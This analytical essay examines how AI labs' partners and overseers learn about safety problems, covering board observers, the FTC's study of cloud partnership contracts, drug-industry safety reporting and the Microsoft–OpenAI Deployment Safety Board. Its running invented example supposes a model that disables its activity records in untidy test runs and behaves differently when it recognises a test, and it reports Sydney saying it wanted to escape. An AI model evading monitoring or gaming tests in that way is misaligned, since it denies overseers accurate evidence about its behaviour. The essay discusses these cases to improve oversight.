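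The federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed by two votes to one. No appeals court had answered the question before, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2019). Writing for the court in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Judge Thomas Hardiman (2019) asked what powers and responsibilities make someone a director. Directors choose the senior officers, control their pay, set high-level policy and decide how to finance the company. They owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders can vote them out. Zou and Downs had no vote and no such duties, and the shareholders could not remove them. Hardiman looked only at how the registration statement described their role, so it did not matter how persuasive they might have been in meetings.

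The ruling decides only who is liable under Section 11. The law firm Proskauer thinks the court hinted that its reasoning could apply more widely (*Third Circuit Discusses Important Differences Between Board Observers and Directors*, 2019). If other courts adopt that reasoning, an observer who hears about a dangerous model would not share the directors' responsibility for deciding what to do about it.

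Observers do not owe the lab a director's duties, which has mixed effects on safety. A partner may be more willing to send someone to board meetings if hearing bad news does not make that person answerable for it. But the observer also has no duty to the lab to speak up. A director who ignored clear evidence that a model was likely to hurt people could face a claim for breach of duty, but an observer could ignore the same evidence without that risk.

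The observer's duty of confidentiality is contractual as well. NVCA's form once required observers to act in a "fiduciary manner" with information, but Gasaway and Winter report that it dropped the phrase in 2020. Observers can still be sued for misusing information. If they learn facts that would move a share price, neither they nor the investor can trade until those facts are public, and Gasaway and Winter suggest that an investor who wants to trade should withdraw its observer.

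### How common observers are, and what they do

Observers are common in venture capital. In an NVCA survey of finance chiefs for the last quarter of 2023, 82% of venture capital firms used them, including every firm managing more than $500 million. The law professors Nizan Geslevich Packin and Anat Alon-Beck analyse the results in *Board Observers*. Gasaway and Winter report that 21% of the firms planned to increase their number of observers, and suggest that founders have become less willing to give up board seats and that funding rounds have grown. The lead investor may get a director, while the others settle for an observer or a quarterly update.

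The figures count firms that have a board observer at one or more of the companies they invest in. They do not show what share of boards have an observer, or how often boards send observers out. Most of the firms are financial investors with no competing product, so a chair has less reason to exclude their observers than to exclude an observer from Microsoft or Google.

An account on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes observers as people who hear the discussion, read the board papers and press the investor's interests. A good observer can change a decision without a vote by asking a question that the directors must answer. Packin and Alon-Beck note that many startup boards decide by consensus, which makes a vote less important. They also raise the possibility that observers have a chilling effect on directors. This would harm discussion on a lab's board if, for example, a director hesitated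 to call a model unsafe in front of an observer from an important customer.

### Microsoft's eight months, and Apple's unused seat

Microsoft did not announce its observer's name, but press reports in January 2024 identified her as Dee Templeton, a vice president who managed technology and research partnerships. She had already begun attending meetings. Her job put her in a good position to pass a concern to the right engineers at Microsoft, if the contract allowed it.

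OpenAI's board had a lot to discuss during those months. In May 2024 the company launched GPT-4o, and Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and complained publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. Later that month the board set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). No public record shows which of these discussions Templeton heard, whether the board ever sent her out, or whether Microsoft changed anything because of what she learned, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the seat worked well.

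In early July 2024, press reports said that Apple would get an observer too. Apple had agreed the month before to build ChatGPT into its devices, and Phil Schiller, who runs its App Store, was due to take the seat. Apple would have had an observer without owning shares. It was interested in how the product behaved on its customers' phones, which is closer to safety than an ordinary investor's interest in the share price.

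On 9 July Microsoft wrote to OpenAI that it was giving up its observer seat, effective immediately. It said that the new board had made significant progress and that it no longer considered its limited role necessary. Competition regulators were examining the partnership at the time, and Packin and Alon-Beck present the regulators' scrutiny as the cause. Both explanations may be true. Microsoft had wanted the seat after a crisis of confidence in the board, and by July it could plausibly say that the crisis was over, but the timing suggests that regulators at least made the seat less attractive. Schiller never took Apple's seat, and reports the same week said that Apple would not have an observer after all.

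OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors, including Microsoft, Apple and the investment firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. It would use them to report progress on its mission and strengthen collaboration on "safety and security". Press reports described the meetings as part of a new approach under Sarah Friar, who had just become OpenAI's chief financial officer.

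OpenAI does not appear to have published dates, agendas or attendance lists for the stakeholder meetings, so it is unclear how often they took place or whether safety was ever a serious part of them. Even if they took place as promised, they were a poorer source of information than the observer seat. An observer normally receives the papers that managers prepared for the directors, with some removed. At a stakeholder meeting, managers choose what to present, and they are addressing several companies that compete with one another, so they would be unlikely to describe an unfixed vulnerability.

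One advantage of such meetings is that they can include the partner's safety staff as well as a single executive. OpenAI has not said whether safety staff attended.

### Observers placed for safety

Two observers on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company also sit on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and belong to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Their role is unrelated to protecting an investor's money.

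The committee was not independent of management when OpenAI (2024) formed it on 28 May 2024, because Altman was one of its four members. Its task was to make recommendations to the full board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how AI models fail under attack, joined that summer, and OpenAI presented him as a technical director for its governance. In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. OpenAI said the committee would receive briefings on the safety evaluations of major models and could, together with the full board, delay a release until the company dealt with its concerns.

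The arrangement became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm. After reviewing the plan for about a year, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments. California recorded these in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection. The commitments gave the SSC its power to halt a release and require other safety measures. On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider its mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

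Under the same commitments, the committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the commercial one. He has "full observation rights" at the commercial board's meetings and receives the information it gets about AI safety. The attorneys general also asked that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the commercial board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. The two boards otherwise overlap heavily, and Bret Taylor chairs both.

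Paul Christiano became the second such director in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the commercial board. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The attorneys general attached the observer rights to the committee's chair, so it is less clear what Christiano is entitled to see if the company objects.

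Kolter and Christiano are observers, so they cannot vote on the commercial board, but in most other respects they are better placed than a partner's observer. They owe fiduciary duties to a charity whose mission includes safety, they understand the evidence, and their committee can act on it. The company would also struggle to justify excluding them on competitive grounds, because the Foundation sells no rival model.

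Privilege is less certain. In *Teleglobe*, the appeals court recognised that a parent company and its subsidiaries often share lawyers as joint clients. The Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company through its power over the directors, so the same reasoning probably lets the lawyers speak in front of Kolter without waiving privilege. However, the Foundation holds only about a quarter of the shares, and no court appears to have considered a structure like this one.

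These rights don't let Microsoft see OpenAI's safety work. Kolter receives information for the Foundation, and he has no general permission to share it with a partner. In November 2025, the Associated Press asked him whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Christiano's government post doesn't provide a way to share such information either. The Foundation's announcement states that as a senior adviser he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

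### Two observers in the invented example

In the invented example, the lab's board meets three weeks before the release. The managers' summary again leaves out the 14 untidy runs in 200 in which the model switched off its activity records. Suppose the partner has an observer on the NVCA terms, without the ground for excluding competitors, and the lab also has a safety observer with rights like Kolter's.

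The partner's observer reads that there was one failure in 200 and sees no reason to worry. If the directors' papers include a tester's written objection, the lab can remove it from the observer's copy as highly confidential without telling her. When the chair reaches that item, the lab's lawyer joins the meeting and the observer has to leave. She could tell her employer that the board had a private discussion just before a launch, which is a useful but vague clue.

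If the chair lets her stay for the engineering part, she hears about the 14 failures. She can tell her employer, but the employer has agreed to use the information only in connection with its investment. Her best course is to ask the chair, before she leaves the room, for permission to send the results to the partner's safety engineers. If the chair refuses, the partner could run its own test of the model on untidy tasks and rely on those results, though the lab might then complain that the idea for the test came from its board meeting.

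The safety observer starts with the same incomplete summary. He knows from his own research that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, so he asks whether anyone checked for that. He then learns about the untidy runs and the remarks in the model's written reasoning. His committee asks for the transcripts and postpones the release until the testers can explain the gap.

The partner then learns that the launch date has moved, perhaps without being told why. If the testers find a fix within the three weeks, the date doesn't move. The partner puts the model into its products on the first day, and its engineers have no particular reason to check whether activity is still being recorded.

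## Contract rights to information without a board seat

A partner without a board seat can still learn a good deal about a lab through its contracts with the lab. An investment, cloud or resale agreement may require the lab to share documents, give notice of its plans or let the partner's staff work in its offices. Companies rarely publish these terms. The fullest account comes from the FTC, which used its legal powers to obtain the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic.

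### How the FTC staff got the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to the five companies in those partnerships: Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet.

The orders relied on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel a company to answer questions and produce documents for a study without accusing it of anything. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the agency's staff published their findings in January 2025.

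The staff had to protect trade secrets, so they anonymised much of what they found and blacked out many passages. They often write that "at least one" partnership includes a term, without saying which. Some terms have also changed because Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025. The study is therefore good evidence that such rights exist, but it reveals little about what any one partner can see today.

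### Consultation and advance notice

The FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. The staff said partners had used these rights to varying degrees.

If a contract requires a lab to notify its partner of important decisions, the partner would probably learn the date of a model release. It would learn of a bad test result only if the notice had to include the evidence behind the decision. Managers who put off investigating a result may not think they have made a decision, so they may see no need to notify the partner.

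Consultation is more promising because the partner can ask questions. But the conversations are between senior executives, who may know little about the tests. At the Musk trial, Nadella described Microsoft's right to take part in "major decisions", yet Microsoft got no useful warning of Altman's dismissal. The right concerned decisions affecting Microsoft's sales of the technology, and OpenAI's directors may not have thought it covered the choice of a chief executive.

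### Access to the model and its figures

Several partnerships gave cloud companies access to some of the labs' core technology, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. The documents also described access to model specifications and the labs' processes for testing and deploying models.

A specification describes what a product is meant to do. The staff's example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. A partner can use a specification to recognise a failure, but not to learn how often the model fails. Knowing how the lab tests the model is more useful, because an experienced reader might notice weaknesses in the tests, such as every task looking like an exam. A right to test the model is better still, because it lets the partner produce its own evidence.

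The cloud companies had commercial reasons for wanting this access. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and a respondent wrote of the risk that partners would start "cloning" a lab's research. The material may therefore go to people who build models and who may not be looking for safety problems. At least one cloud company could use the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Those outputs might include dangerous answers, but an engineer collecting good training examples could discard them.

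Partners received business figures more regularly. One cloud company viewed weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and at least one contract explicitly required the parties to exchange financial and performance information. Revenue is a poor warning of a safety problem because it falls only after customers have noticed something and left. Still, these figures show that a lab can report to a partner every week when the partner cares enough to ask.

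Cloud companies also see which models their own customers use, and how heavily. They have seen more of this usage as they have sold more of the labs' models. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cluster of complaints on one of these marketplaces could be the earliest sign of an incident, and the lab would then depend on the cloud company to pass them on.

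### Engineers inside the other company

At least one partnership allowed the companies to exchange employees, who could join teams at the other company, develop products there and spend most of their time on its work. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property.

An embedded engineer can learn safety information that isn't in any document. She may hear a tester say that a model seems evasive weeks before anyone writes a report, and she doesn't need to know in advance what to ask. Of the rights in the FTC study, the right to embed engineers seems the most likely to convey staff dissent.

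An employee visiting a partner company may be limited in how she can use what she learns there about safety. The staff describe one company's interest in having engineers work on faster responses, fine-tuning and model design, and none of those jobs includes reviewing safety. An exchange agreement will normally restrict what information she may take back to her employer. If she reports her hosts' doubts anyway, they may stop speaking freely in front of her. If she tells only a friend on her old team, the warning may never reach anyone who can delay a product.

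To make the arrangement work for safety, a lab and its partner could place an engineer with the lab's testers and give her written permission to report to a named safety lead at the partner. The study does not describe a role like this.

### Clauses that require simultaneous release

A cloud company that sells a lab's model doesn't want customers to find a newer version on the lab's own service. One told the FTC that it had sought parity with the lab's service on several points, and that its "core ask" was for models and updates to be released on both at the same time. At least one partnership effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud.

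This may help safety information reach the partner. Its engineers probably need the model before release day to get it running on their servers, which gives them a chance to test it. If the clause covers updates, a fix for a vulnerability should also reach the partner's customers as soon as it reaches the lab's.

The same clause makes a gradual launch harder. A lab might prefer to release a model on its own service and watch for problems for two weeks before supplying it to the cloud companies. Under a strict parity clause, the lab's customers and the cloud companies' customers are exposed to any undiscovered fault from the same day.

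If the lab is not allowed to launch before its partner, a partner with doubts could delay the lab by refusing to launch. A careful lab would negotiate an exception, but it is unclear from the published description whether the parties agreed to one.

### What the study did not ask

The FTC was studying competition. In its orders, it asked for the agreements and the reasons for them, details of each company's influence over the other, analyses of the deals' effects, documents about exclusivity and market conditions, and material the companies had given to other governments. It did not ask about test results, incidents, vulnerabilities or reviews before release. The FTC staff mentioned partners sharing safety matters in only one passage of their findings, which repeats OpenAI's promise of stakeholder meetings after Microsoft gave up its observer seat.

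The contracts may have contained safety clauses. The companies had to produce all their agreements, including side letters, and identify the subjects of their regular meetings, so any safety clause should have been among those papers. But staff were studying competition and had little reason to describe one. They did not mention the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint body through which Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed models before release, although it already existed.

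### Anthropic's shares and financing agreements

Anthropic's listing made some of its contracts public. According to its registration statement of 26 October 2026, the company's main shares are either Class A, which carry one vote each, or Class N, which carry no votes except where the law requires it. The only other difference between the two classes is a conversion rule. Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners".

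A nonvoting Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a partner can't gain votes by holding its shares longer. Zinner reports that the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the November listing, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, all received Class N shares.

Non-voting stock also affects what the public can see, because the prospectus defines principal holders and related persons by their voting securities. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that this leaves Amazon and Google out of the sections meant to show a company's dealings with its most important owners. Readers have to look for the company's dealings with them in the commercial sections and the exhibits.

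Rijo lists an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Broadcom and Google among the 33 exhibits. The Broadcom agreement shows how closely such a contract can regulate a risk that worries the lender. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued during a defined "Breach Period".

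Google also attached conditions to its funding. In April 2026 it committed $10 billion immediately and a further $30 billion that depended on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Zinner explains that $20 billion remained available by the time of the listing, and that Google's purchase of about $10 billion in shares cut this to $10 billion. The milestones include revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. To apply these terms, the partners need figures on revenue and capacity, from which they can learn little about how a model behaves.

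No public account of the agreements appears to describe a duty to report a safety event, or a payment that depends on one. Such a duty could be in one of the blacked-out passages. A serious incident might affect a payment indirectly if it drove away customers and Anthropic missed a revenue target as a result. Google would then learn of the missed target, perhaps months after the incident.

### What usually ends when a company lists

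An investors' rights agreement mostly deals with selling shares and following a company's finances. The 2015 agreement at the biotechnology company Editas Medicine has a typical layout, with a section on information that covers financial statements, inspection, observers and the end of those rights.

The inspection right is the most useful of these for safety. It usually lets a large investor visit the company, examine its records and talk to its officers at reasonable times. An investor could ask the head of safety whether any recent test had gone badly. The company can normally hold back trade secrets and legal advice, as it can from a board observer, so the investor might get an answer but not the test transcripts.

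Foreign investors may have to accept fewer information rights. US national security officials can review investments that give a foreign investor certain kinds of access to sensitive companies. The model agreement from NVCA (2025) lists rights that can trigger a review, including access to "material non-public technical information" and a board seat or observer. A foreign partner that gives up this access to avoid a review may be unable to receive details of a dangerous capability.

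Information and inspection rights, like observer rights, normally end when a company lists its shares. Anthropic's agreement would be unusual if those rights lasted beyond November 2026. Supply and resale contracts don't depend on whether the shares trade publicly, so Amazon and Google are now more likely to hear about a faulty model as Anthropic's suppliers and distributors than as its shareholders.

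### What any shareholder can demand

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records without having to negotiate for that right, as long as their purpose is reasonably related to their interest as shareholders. Owners of non-voting shares have the same right.

Judges used to order companies to produce emails when formal records did not answer the question. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the law by listing what counts as books and records. The items most relevant to safety are:

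- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of what the board or committee decided
- materials the company gave the board or a committee in connection with its decisions

The other items include the company's charter, recent annual financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. A shareholder must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. To get other specific records, they generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential. The court has more latitude if the company failed to keep basic records such as minutes.

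These limits make Section 220 a poor source of warnings. An engineer's table of failure rates falls outside the list unless somebody gave it to the board. The company has five business days to answer a demand before the shareholder can sue, and a contested case can take months. A partner that wants to protect its customers must explain how its request relates to its interest as a shareholder. If it suspects wrongdoing, it needs some credible evidence before it can inspect any records.

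The right is more useful after an accident. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A shareholder used Section 220 to obtain board records, which showed no regular discussion of food safety. The records helped him persuade the Delaware Supreme Court, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), to let his lawsuit against the directors proceed. A shareholder in a lab could likewise use board minutes to find out whether directors had ever asked about a danger.

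Public benefit corporations must also give shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how they have promoted their public purpose and the interests of people their conduct affects. Given Anthropic's stated purpose, its statement could reasonably discuss safety. But the board chooses the standards for measuring progress, and a company may release and replace a model between statements.

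### How drug companies exchange safety reports

Drug companies write contracts specifically to share safety information. When one company develops a drug and another sells it, they usually sign a safety data exchange agreement, which sets out how each will tell the other about suspected side effects.

The law gives drug companies a strong reason to set out in their contracts how they will share safety information. In the European Union, a company authorised to sell a drug must report suspected serious reactions within 15 days and other suspected reactions within 90. Under EU guidance, its contracts with partners should specify how and how quickly they exchange safety information. In the United States, a distributor named on a drug's label can meet its own duty to report serious cases by sending them to the company that holds the approval within five calendar days.

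The definitions allow little delay. A report is valid once it identifies a patient, a person reporting the case, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, even without proof that the drug was to blame. A reaction is serious if it threatens life, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes death, lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also treat other medically important events as serious.

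The agreement then typically names safety contacts at both companies, sets a deadline for forwarding each kind of report, and settles which company will inform each regulator. The companies also regularly compare their lists of cases. If one has sent 40 reports and the other has received 38, they can look for the missing two.

Even a detailed system depends on people recognising safety information. In 2012 British inspectors found that Roche had collected about 80,000 reports through a patient support programme in the United States without properly assessing them as possible evidence of side effects. More than 15,000 of them concerned deaths, which the patients' illnesses may have caused. European regulators later concluded that the reports did not change the balance of the drugs' benefits and risks.

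### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug company that ignores its reporting duties can face penalties from a regulator, so its agreement with a partner helps it obey the law. AI law gives less support to an agreement between a lab and a partner. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. This documentation is useful background, but it doesn't replace telling a partner about a new failure within days of discovering it.

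Unlike a tablet, which has the same ingredients wherever a patient takes it, a model can behave differently depending on its version, instructions, tools and safeguards. A report that omits these details may be impossible to check. An AI agreement would also have to cover alarming behaviour found in tests, before anyone has been harmed, and the companies would need to agree on what counts as alarming.

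Unlike a report of a drug's side effect, which is rarely dangerous in itself, a description of an AI vulnerability may show an attacker how to exploit it. An AI agreement might therefore require prompt notice of a flaw and its severity, with the technical details sent later through a more secure channel. The lab will also worry about sharing detailed test results with a partner that has competing models, because the results can reveal how the lab trains and evaluates its own.

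Reports about AI models are in one respect easier to check than reports about drugs. Engineers can often run a model 200 times on the same task, while doctors can't give a patient the same illness 200 times to find out whether a drug caused a reaction. A partner that receives a good report about a model may therefore be able to check it within a day.

### Two contracts in the invented example

Suppose the lab and partner in the invented example have the kinds of rights that the FTC staff described. Four weeks before release, the partner receives notice of the launch date. Its weekly figures show healthy revenue. Neither the notice nor the figures include the fact that the model switched off its activity records in 14 of 200 untidy runs.

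One of the partner's engineers is working at the lab to make the model faster. Over lunch she hears that the untidy runs went badly. Her exchange agreement bars her from reporting anything outside her project, so she asks her manager at the lab, who says the testers are looking into it. The partner receives the model ten days before release, and its engineers check that it runs properly on their servers.

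The partner could demand records under Section 220, but it has no evidence of wrongdoing to support the demand. Even if it obtained the board's papers, the managers' summary in them would show only the single failure in 200 exam-style runs.

Suppose the companies have also signed an agreement modelled on those in the drug industry. The lab must report any case of a model disabling or evading monitoring, in testing or in use, within five days of any employee seeing it, even if no one has explained the behaviour. The report goes to a named safety engineer at the partner and must give the results for every style of test, along with the model's version and safeguards.

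The partner now learns of the 14 failures at least 23 days before release. If the five-day period began only after the testers had spent ten days looking for a mundane explanation, the partner could have as few as 13 days' notice. Managers could still break the agreement by leaving out the untidy runs. To make that harder, the two safety contacts compare a weekly list taken directly from the testers' log.

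The partner's safety engineer asks for the transcripts and runs messy tasks of her own. If the model switches off its records again, she can recommend keeping the model out of the partner's products. Under a strict simultaneous-release clause, the lab would then need the partner's consent to launch the model without the partner.

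## Joint review before release: the Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI went beyond exchanging reports by setting up a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to examine new models before release. The DSB was not a board of directors, and it was separate from OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which came later.

Microsoft (2023) gave the fullest public description of the DSB in a few paragraphs written for the British government, which had asked AI companies about their safety policies before a summit. Most of the evidence about how the board worked in practice comes from former OpenAI staff and directors, some of whom gave it under oath at the 2026 trial.

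### The steps of a review

Microsoft wrote that the companies set up the DSB's processes in 2021, before any law or public commitment required them to. They agreed that a model that reached a set capability threshold would need a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a product. Microsoft did not publish the thresholds.

Staff then prepared "artefacts", Microsoft's term for written records of the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them, for the DSB. The records could include evaluations by outsiders and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The DSB's review also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do, because developers don't fully know this when they finish training a model.

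Microsoft also reviewed the finished product on its own. A product can be safer than the model inside it if engineers add filters and limits, or riskier if it gives the model new tools or a larger audience.

On paper, this gave Microsoft better safety information than any contract right the FTC staff described. The artefacts gave written test results to people whose job was to judge them. Microsoft also had to share information with OpenAI, because it needed a review before putting a new model into its own products.

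Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4. But in 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told the *New York Times* that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of technology based on GPT-4 (Roose, 2024). The companies may have started the process in 2021 and given the body its final form later. Former insiders generally call it the DSB whichever period they are describing.

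### Who could block a release

No public document appears to list the DSB's members or explain what happened if the two companies disagreed. In the recorded disputes, insiders and Microsoft's spokesman all refer to the DSB's "approval", so the board could presumably withhold it. The disputes also show that it ruled on individual features as well as whole models, and that it sometimes approved things retroactively.

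The DSB had no clear means of enforcement. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had early versions months before their release. No technical barrier seems to have stopped a Microsoft product team from making one available to customers. The DSB depended on product teams to submit their plans and then wait.

OpenAI's directors do not seem to have received the DSB's decisions automatically. They heard about approvals from Altman, and a director who wanted to check had to ask for the papers. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, chaired by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, brought together senior executives to settle difficult questions. A serious dispute at the DSB might well have gone to Smith and Scott, but Microsoft did not describe such a link. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's directors ever saw a DSB decision.

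### The test in India

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney on users in India since late 2020. In February 2023 it told Semafor that those tests used "earlier models". It did not mention that it had also used an early version of OpenAI's next model, which it received in the summer of 2022, to produce some of the answers that its search engine, Bing, gave to users in India later that year. The DSB had not reviewed this experiment, which Microsoft has since called a "small flight", its term for a test on a fraction of users.

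Accounts differ on what OpenAI knew beforehand. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker* found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, had heard that the DSB learned of the test only afterwards, through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. Both accounts could be true if the people who gave the advice assumed that Microsoft had taken it.

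At least one warning was public. A user in India complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 (Fortune, 2023), nearly eleven weeks before the company launched a similar chatbot to a wider public. The user may have been talking to the early GPT-4 or to one of the older models, since Microsoft was testing both.

OpenAI's directors found out by chance when an employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a passage from *The New Yorker* that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". It is unclear how long after the test this happened. The employee seems to have thought that McCauley might already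 know, an assumption that commonly keeps news from spreading inside a company.

The public learned of the test in June 2024, when Kokotajlo described it to the *New York Times*. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied the account, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw withdrew the denial after the article appeared. He said that Microsoft had found the small test "after more research", and he confirmed that the DSB had not reviewed it beforehand but had approved it later.

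The denial did some damage before the correction. Platformer, in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, warned readers not to expect dramatic revelations from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, and pointed out that Microsoft denied his one specific complaint. The NZ Herald republished the first version of the *Times* article, so its readers saw the denial without the correction. Kokotajlo was right, but he had learned the facts second-hand and could not produce a document to support them.

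Microsoft's correction also raises a question about how information moved inside the company. If the DSB approved the test later, some Microsoft employees must have known about it. Yet about a year and a half after the test, the company's spokesman either did not know or had received wrong information. Microsoft's description of the DSB for the British government, written during that time, cites GPT-4 as an example of the process but does not mention the exception.

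The companies no longer seem to dispute the main facts. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the DSB evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). The commentary site Tokenfeed adds that she did not consider the model especially dangerous but worried about the precedent.

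People still disagree about how much the breach mattered. Kokotajlo complained that the DSB, once it knew about the breach, did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the chatbot more widely. Microsoft says the DSB gave its approval. Both may be describing the same decision. A late review could still have protected future users, though not the people in the test.

### The approvals that Helen Toner could not find

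According to a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Farrow gave a similar account, writing that Toner asked for documentation and found that the most controversial features did not have approval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

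DSB members, including those from Microsoft, would have known which features they had approved. But they had no reason to know what Altman was telling the directors, so they could not correct him. Toner could have caught the error immediately if the DSB had sent its decisions to the directors itself.

Altman may have made an honest mistake, such as confusing an approval he expected with one the DSB had given, or repeating what a colleague told him. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected allegations in Hagey's account, but it is unclear whether they included this one. The directors came to see the episode as part of a pattern. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified they had "real doubts" about relying on Altman's word.

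It is also unclear whether the other two features reached users without approval. If neither did, the DSB was doing its job, and the failure was in what the directors heard about it.

### OpenAI's warning about Bing

Early in 2023, Microsoft was about to add a chatbot to Bing, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly, because reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the warning that June, and Lokmat Times (2023) carried a news agency's summary.

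Microsoft released the chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February. Within days Kevin Roose, the journalist who later reported on the India test, had a long conversation with it in which it called itself Sydney, told him it wanted to escape and said it loved him. Microsoft then limited users to five questions per conversation, because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones. Roach concluded in Digital Trends that OpenAI's reported warnings were valid.

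In this case, Microsoft heard the concern before the launch and decided to go ahead. The public learned of the warning about four months later. Microsoft did not confirm that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 until five weeks after the launch, on the day OpenAI announced the model, GeekWire reported.

Microsoft has a reasonable defence. It wrote that its staff and OpenAI's had tested the model extensively together, and that a team of experts had then tested the chatbot in numerous rounds. It released the chatbot gradually so it could fix problems before more people used it. A company can't foresee everything users will try, and Microsoft did fix this problem quickly. But the forum complaint from India had already given Microsoft some evidence of how the chatbot behaved with ordinary users, and it might not have needed a public launch to find out more.

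It is unclear who at OpenAI gave the warning or whether it went through the DSB. Shaw said that the DSB's predecessor approved the launch, which makes the warning harder to explain. OpenAI's representatives may have approved the model while colleagues objected to the timing, or they may have voiced doubts and then agreed to the launch. Without the papers, outsiders can't tell whether anyone considered the warning during the formal review.

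Microsoft's executives also had a reason to discount OpenAI's warning. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it would face less competition if Bing's chatbot arrived later. The *Journal* reported that the launches of both chatbots had caused tension between the companies. OpenAI's concern was evidently sound, but a warning is easier to dismiss when it comes from a competitor. Transcripts of the strange answers would have been harder to dismiss than a general plea to slow down.

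### An exemption that the lawyers may never have given

The last recorded problem is Altman's alleged claim that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the DSB's review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video in May 2026 that he had told her this. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

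Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure that the model went through the DSB anyway, according to Tokenfeed. But Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, after falsely telling others that it did not need one. If Murati and Molo meant the same model, Murati is the better source, because she was there and testified under oath, while Molo was setting out facts for an expert witness to assume.

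The expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side was paying. He said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This is sensible, because if a company judges a skipped review only by whether anyone was hurt, managers will learn that they can skip reviews whenever they feel confident about a model.

Murati's check was simple, but it depended on her doubting her chief executive. A stricter rule would have required the lawyers to send any exemption in writing to the DSB, where Microsoft's members could have seen it and objected.

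### Why the DSB was a weak check

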